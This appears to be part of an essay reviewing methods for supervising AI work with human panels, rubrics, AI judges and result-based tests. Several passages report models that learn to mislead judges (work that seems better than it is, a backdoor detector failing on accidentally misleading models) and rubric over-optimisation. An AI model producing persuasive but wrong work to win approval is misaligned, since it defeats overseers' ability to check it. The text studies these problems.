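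Supervisors could plant known faults in some works to see whether judges notice them. That would test the judges' attention, but it might miss the problem that Wen and colleagues found, because the trained model's programs contained fewer of the common errors that people check for. Software may miss it too. The researchers tried a detection method that was almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models that had become misleading by accident.

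### More judges

Suppose five judges choose independently between two poems and go with the majority. If each judge has a chance *p* of picking the better poem, the majority picks it with a chance of

10*p*<sup>3</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + 5*p*<sup>4</sup>(1 − *p*) + *p*<sup>5</sup>.

If five judges make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 68% of the time when each judge is right 60% of the time, but only 32% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. If the readers in the first row of Wen's table had made their mistakes independently, and equally often on every question, a majority vote of five would have been right about 34% of the time, compared with 41.5% for individual readers.

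Most panels are probably good at judging ordinary work and bad at judging work that seems better than it is. For example, judges might be right 80% of the time on half the pairs and 40% on the other half.

| Judges voting | Right on ordinary pairs | Right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 11 | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 2% | 51% |

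Adding judges to this panel helps slightly at first, then makes it worse. A single judge's overall accuracy of 60% isn't enough to predict this, because the effect depends on how the errors are spread across the pairs. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which pairs are misleading.

### Choosing judges and asking them for reasons

Replacing general readers with experts helps only if the experts notice what general readers miss, and even then the experts may not agree much with each other. For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) hired ten professional designers, in two panels of five, to compare posters, logos and other designs by four image generators. The designers worked blind, had no time limit for choosing, and earned about $90 an hour.

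| How the five designers split | Share of pairs | If all five had tossed coins |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% |

With these splits, any two designers agreed on about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. They agreed on about 61% when judging whether the lettering matched the request, and about 55% when judging colour harmony. A company that recorded only the winner would treat nearly half of these pairs as settled even though one more vote could have changed or tied the result.

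Discussion can raise agreement. For *TASTE*, which is unrelated to the other project of that name, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research. The researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the labels that the researchers were strongly confident about, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

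Discussion helps when one person has missed something, such as a flaw in the method, but it can also spread the opinion of whoever argues best. Keeping the scores from before the discussion and the reason for each change would help to distinguish these effects. The confidence filter also has a drawback, because it removes the proposals that experts find hardest to judge, which are the ones where a supervisor most needs help.

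Written reasons are most useful when they point to something in the work. Another reader can check a claim like "the second witness contradicts the first," but not one like "the story is weak." In the passage task, a judge with more time could have searched the text for a quotation the model had made up.

The reason people give for a judgment may not be what led them to it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, cite research in which scientific reviewers formed an overall impression and then used the official criteria to justify it. Court judges have also described deciding by hunch and reasoning afterwards. So a supervisor should treat a stated reason as a claim about the work to check, not as a record of how someone decided.

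### Hiding labels and keeping disagreement

Blind evaluation and randomly assigned labels deal with prejudice about who made a work, but neither protects against work that seems better than it is. Wen's judges didn't know which version of the model had written the text they read, but the text still misled them. People who supervise AI also usually know that all the work they review is AI-made, though they can still hide which model produced each piece, as Zhu's team did by giving the image generators code names.

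To preserve disagreement among raters, a dataset has to record the votes as well as the winner. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict what share of the designers preferred each image, so a 3–2 split counted as 60% support rather than a clear win. They gave more weight to pairs on which the designers agreed. The resulting scores reflect close calls more accurately, but a generator trained to maximise them may still produce only the option that narrowly won.

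It also matters whether raters disagree because of random error or because they form rival camps. Zhu and colleagues looked for camps by counting cycles, in which a majority prefers image A to B, B to C and C to A. Random rankings would produce a cycle for about 21% of requests, but the designers produced one for 6% to 15%, depending on what they were judging. The researchers concluded that the designers shared a weak common ranking and didn't form camps.

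That conclusion doesn't follow from the cycles alone. If three designers always ranked the images in one order and the other two always ranked them in reverse, the majority would always match the three and there would be no cycles. Recording each judge's votes under a code name is a better safeguard, because it shows whether the same judges repeatedly vote together.

### How much of a preference fits in a rubric

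A rubric replaces "Which story is better?" with narrower questions that an AI judge can apply to millions of texts. This works only as far as people can put what they value into words, which is what Spangher, Huang and their colleagues tried to measure. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgments that people had already made for their own purposes, such as upvoting a story, accepting a scientific paper or awarding a prize. For each of 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, they built three kinds of model:

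- The verifiable model uses only programs, which might test whether code runs or measure how a story's paragraphs are arranged.
- The articulable model adds written criteria, which a language model applies. For stories, these include whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the text aloud.
- The full model also learns directly from the texts and people's choices, so it can pick up patterns that no criterion describes.

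The researchers scored each model by how often it ranked a text that people had chosen higher than one they hadn't. Guessing would score 50%. For upvotes on Reddit stories, the articulable model scored 66.5% and the full model 79.2%. The written criteria therefore captured 16.5 of the full model's 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. The remaining 43% is the articulability gap.

Part of that gap may have nothing to do with taste, because the full model can learn from anything linked to upvotes, such as when someone posted a story. As the researchers corrected for more of these features, the full model's score fell, and they estimated it would level off near 73%. If the articulable model's score stayed the same, the written criteria would then capture about 72%.

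The gaps were widest for creative writing and peer review. In code, mathematics, law and journalism, criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference overall, though less in some individual tasks. They also captured about 85% for jokes, measured by Reddit upvotes, which was more than the researchers expected. There was no gap for best-of lists of stories, which editors or other experts compile, so a rubric may predict an editor's choices better than it predicts a crowd's.

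When the articulable and full models picked different human-written texts as the best in a group, people's actual choice matched the full model's pick 1.5 times as often as the articulable model's for stories. For scientific papers, where choice was measured by citations from other scientists, it matched the full model's pick 4.4 times as often.

Spangher and colleagues also argue that selecting work by stated criteria shifts the selected work away from preferences that are hard to state. They had other models write 18 responses to each prompt, added human responses, and used the articulable and full models to rank them all. The full model's top-ranked response placed at about the 70th percentile in the articulable model's ranking, while the articulable model's top-ranked response placed at only about the 60th percentile in the full model's ranking.

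For one prompt about a necromancer, the articulable model's top pick was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full model's top pick was a first-person account with a distinctive voice and no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's top pick around tenth out of 22.

This shows that the criteria miss some of what the full model rewards. The researchers compared rankings and didn't train a writing model, so the study doesn't show whether training on the criteria would remove those qualities from a model's writing. They also had no human judgments of these AI-written stories, so either model's favourite could be the worse story. No expert wrote any of the criteria for the study, and a good editor's rubric might close some of the gap.

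Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a model to write stories with a fixed rubric. Its rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the untrained model did not consistently improve, which is a case of over-optimisation. They then introduced the criteria gradually, adding a new one every 100 training steps and giving it half the weight. A frozen copy of the original model compared the stories two at a time. People preferred the resulting stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time.

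So the way a company uses a rubric can matter as much as its contents. But the untrained model was small, with 4 billion parameters, and the 70.5% figure doesn't compare the new method with the fixed rubric. In a separate comparison with an AI judge, the new method's stories beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, while a fixed-rubric method's stories beat the untrained model's 57.5% of the time.

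More detailed rules don't always help people apply a rubric. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions and disagreed 60% of the time. Having inspectors review one another's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules didn't.

Some criteria may be impossible to teach a model in words. In research on the limits of articulation, Spangher and colleagues had one language model label texts for a concept and a second model infer the concept from the labels. They predicted that even much larger models would fail on some concepts, such as "comic voice". Yet people agreed at least moderately well on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with. Judgments about those concepts are best left to people, even if an AI judge handles the rest of the rubric.

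### AI judges

AI judges matched the designers poorly, though they are cheap to run and don't get tired. Zhu and colleagues tested six language models that can read images and three programs that score pictures. They agreed with the designers' majority between 49.9% and 54.3% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which rated Picasso and Dalí so low, agreed least often.

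The researchers compare these figures with a ceiling of 74.1%, which is how often a single designer sided with the panel's majority. That ceiling is too high, because each designer's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people tossing coins would each side with the majority about 69% of the time. If we compare each designer with the majority of the other four, and count a tie as half an agreement, the figure drops to about 60%. The small model that Zhu's team trained on the designers' choices scored 61.1%, so it predicted the panel about as well as another designer would.

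Much of the AI judges' trouble came from position bias, a tendency to favour the image in a particular position, either first or second. When the researchers swapped the two images, the least biased model chose the same position again, and so changed its verdict, in 44% of pairs. The most biased model did so in 87%. The standard remedy is to ask in both orders and treat contradictory answers as a tie. This stops the bias from favouring either image but doesn't show which one the model prefers, so the most biased model gave a usable verdict on only 13% of pairs.

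All six of these models were open-weight, and none had more than about 33 billion parameters. Leading models may do better, though Baig and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 matched the experts on only 60% of the AI safety proposals. With 92 pairs, that figure could easily be off by ten points either way.

Using several AI judges raises the same question as using several people, which is whether their mistakes are independent. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Machine Taste*, had AI models rank songs and music videos by 14 K-pop girl groups. The models compared two songs or two silent videos at a time, in both orders and five times in each order. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 to 1. If *m* models take part, the average correlation between two models' rankings is

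(*mW* − 1) / (*m* − 1).

| | Models | *W* across the 14 groups | Average correlation between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 6 | 0.14 to 0.43 | −0.04 to 0.31 |
| Music videos | 28 | 0.47 to 0.77 | 0.45 to 0.76 |

The models agreed little about the songs. One ranked "Hold On Tight" by the group Aespa second out of 30, while two others from the same family ranked it last. The models agreed much more about the videos, but that isn't evidence that they ranked them well, because the 28 entries include different sizes and settings of the same few models, which are likely to make the same mistakes. The researchers collected no human judgments, but they compared the models' video rankings with early YouTube views for three groups. The correlations were positive, from 0.36 to 0.66, but only the highest was statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for running three tests.

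AI judges favour work labelled as human-made even more strongly than people do. A panel of AI judges can therefore reach a confident majority verdict because of a bias they all share, and their agreement will make the verdict look more trustworthy.

### Judging scientific ideas

Many scientific ideas will eventually be tested, but people have to choose among them first. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the puzzles in the scientists' own papers. The researchers collected 25,139 sets of ratings, covering each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and the scientist's willingness to pursue it.

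AI judges rated the same hypotheses, but their scores correlated only weakly with the scientists' (at most 0.35). The AI judges gave nearly everything a fairly good score, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Telling the AI judges to use extreme scores made little difference, so a supervisor who relied on them would have trouble rejecting weak ideas. They also rated the models' hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, in one case by 6.67 to 4.36 on a scale from 1 to 9.

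Bao and colleagues then trained a reward model on the scientists' ratings. In biology, it predicted which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher with 69% accuracy for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. The researchers compare these figures with conference peer review, where independent reviewers agreed 61% of the time about which of two papers was better.

The reward model beat that figure, but its task was different and probably easier, because it predicted how one person had rated two hypotheses. In the peer review comparison, different reviewers had usually scored the two papers, so a strict reviewer could make the better paper look worse. Even in a fair comparison, a higher score would only mean that the model predicted opinions well. The scientists tended to rate hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, so a model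 trained on their ratings could learn the same tendency.

The scientists also knew that the hypotheses were AI-generated. Scientists with more citations were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, although they rated them no lower in quality. Because everyone received the same information, the study can't show how much of this reluctance came from the AI label.

Experts can judge work without being told whether AI made it, as they did in *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compared AI research proposals with human papers from the same year. The experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the papers on likelihood of success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared scored worst, which the researchers take as a sign that the ideas were weak rather than overlooked. That may be right, but experts who favour familiar ideas would give the same ratings. To find out which explanation is right, researchers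 would have to carry out some of the unfamiliar proposals.

### Letting results decide

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores choices of experiment by their results, so it doesn't need raters to agree. A model decides which experiments to run on a fixed AI research problem, and a separate coding model carries them out. The first model sees a score for each attempt as it works, but its final result depends on test data it never sees.

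The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, though the range of uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. A test that measured agreement with experts could not have produced this finding, because a model that chooses better than the experts would lose points each time it disagreed with them. When choices are scored by their results, supervisors can recognise that a model has better judgment than their own without understanding why its choices worked.

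This depends on having a good score. On four of the eight tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a version that hid the scoring method, so the models had to build their own measures of progress. The two models they tested performed about half as well, although with only four tasks the drop wasn't statistically reliable. One model often built its measure from its own training data, which predicted the real score poorly. The researchers also assigned the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can pick problems worth solving.

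*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) let AI agents choose what to test. Six models each read seven recent papers and proposed five experiments at a time, first alone and then as a team. They ranked the experiments and forecast which ones would pass a threshold they had set themselves. Fresh copies of two of the six models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. Trying them all matters because a supervisor who runs only the top choice never finds out whether a rejected one was better.

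The agents' first choices were the most valuable experiment more often than a random pick would have been, but there was no evidence that they beat taking the first experiment the agent had written down. AI judges decided which experiment was most valuable, so this part of the test still relied on opinion.

Even setting the thresholds took some judgment. Four agents tested the same idea about one paper. Three required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed. The reviewers, who were also AI models, all read all four results as support for the idea.

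Kanke also cites research in which experts who didn't know the source of ideas rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. When researchers carried out the ideas, the AI ideas lost their advantage.

### Which tasks people can supervise

How far people can supervise a task depends on what they can eventually compare their judgments with.

| Task | What people can check | What stays a matter of judgment |
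|---|---|---|
| Finding invented quotations, contradictions or garbled lettering | The fault itself | How much it matters |
| Predicting what an audience will choose | What other members of that audience choose | Whether they choose well |
| Choosing experiments on a problem with a score | Results on hidden data | Whether the problem was worth solving |
| Ranking research proposals | Results, if someone also carries out some of the rejected ones | How valuable the results are |
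| Making a model's stories better | Whether new readers prefer them, and still do after rereading | Whether the stories are better |
| Assessing arguments about philosophy or the future of AI | Facts and steps of logic | Whether the conclusion is right |

The methods above can support real supervision in the first three rows. For example, more judges, blind evaluation and a reward model will help predict an audience's choices, because supervisors can check the predictions against what the audience later chooses. For research proposals, supervisors could also fund a few randomly chosen proposals that the panel rejected. That would be expensive, but it would let them test some of the panel's opinions against results.

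The last two rows are harder. Asking readers whether they still admire a story after a month is a better test than recording which one they clicked on after a minute, but companies can't wait a month for each of the thousands of comparisons that training uses. They could check a small sample that way and see how often readers still agreed with their quick choices.

Philosophical arguments and forecasts about advanced AI may never get even that much of a test. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) point out that many of the tasks people hope AI will do to help manage its own risks offer no practical way to get evidence about whether an answer was right. Experts can still catch factual errors and bad logic. But if a company trains a model on their approval, the model's arguments may get better at winning approval without being more correct.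 This happened with Wen and colleagues' reading questions, but here the company would have no answer key to detect it.
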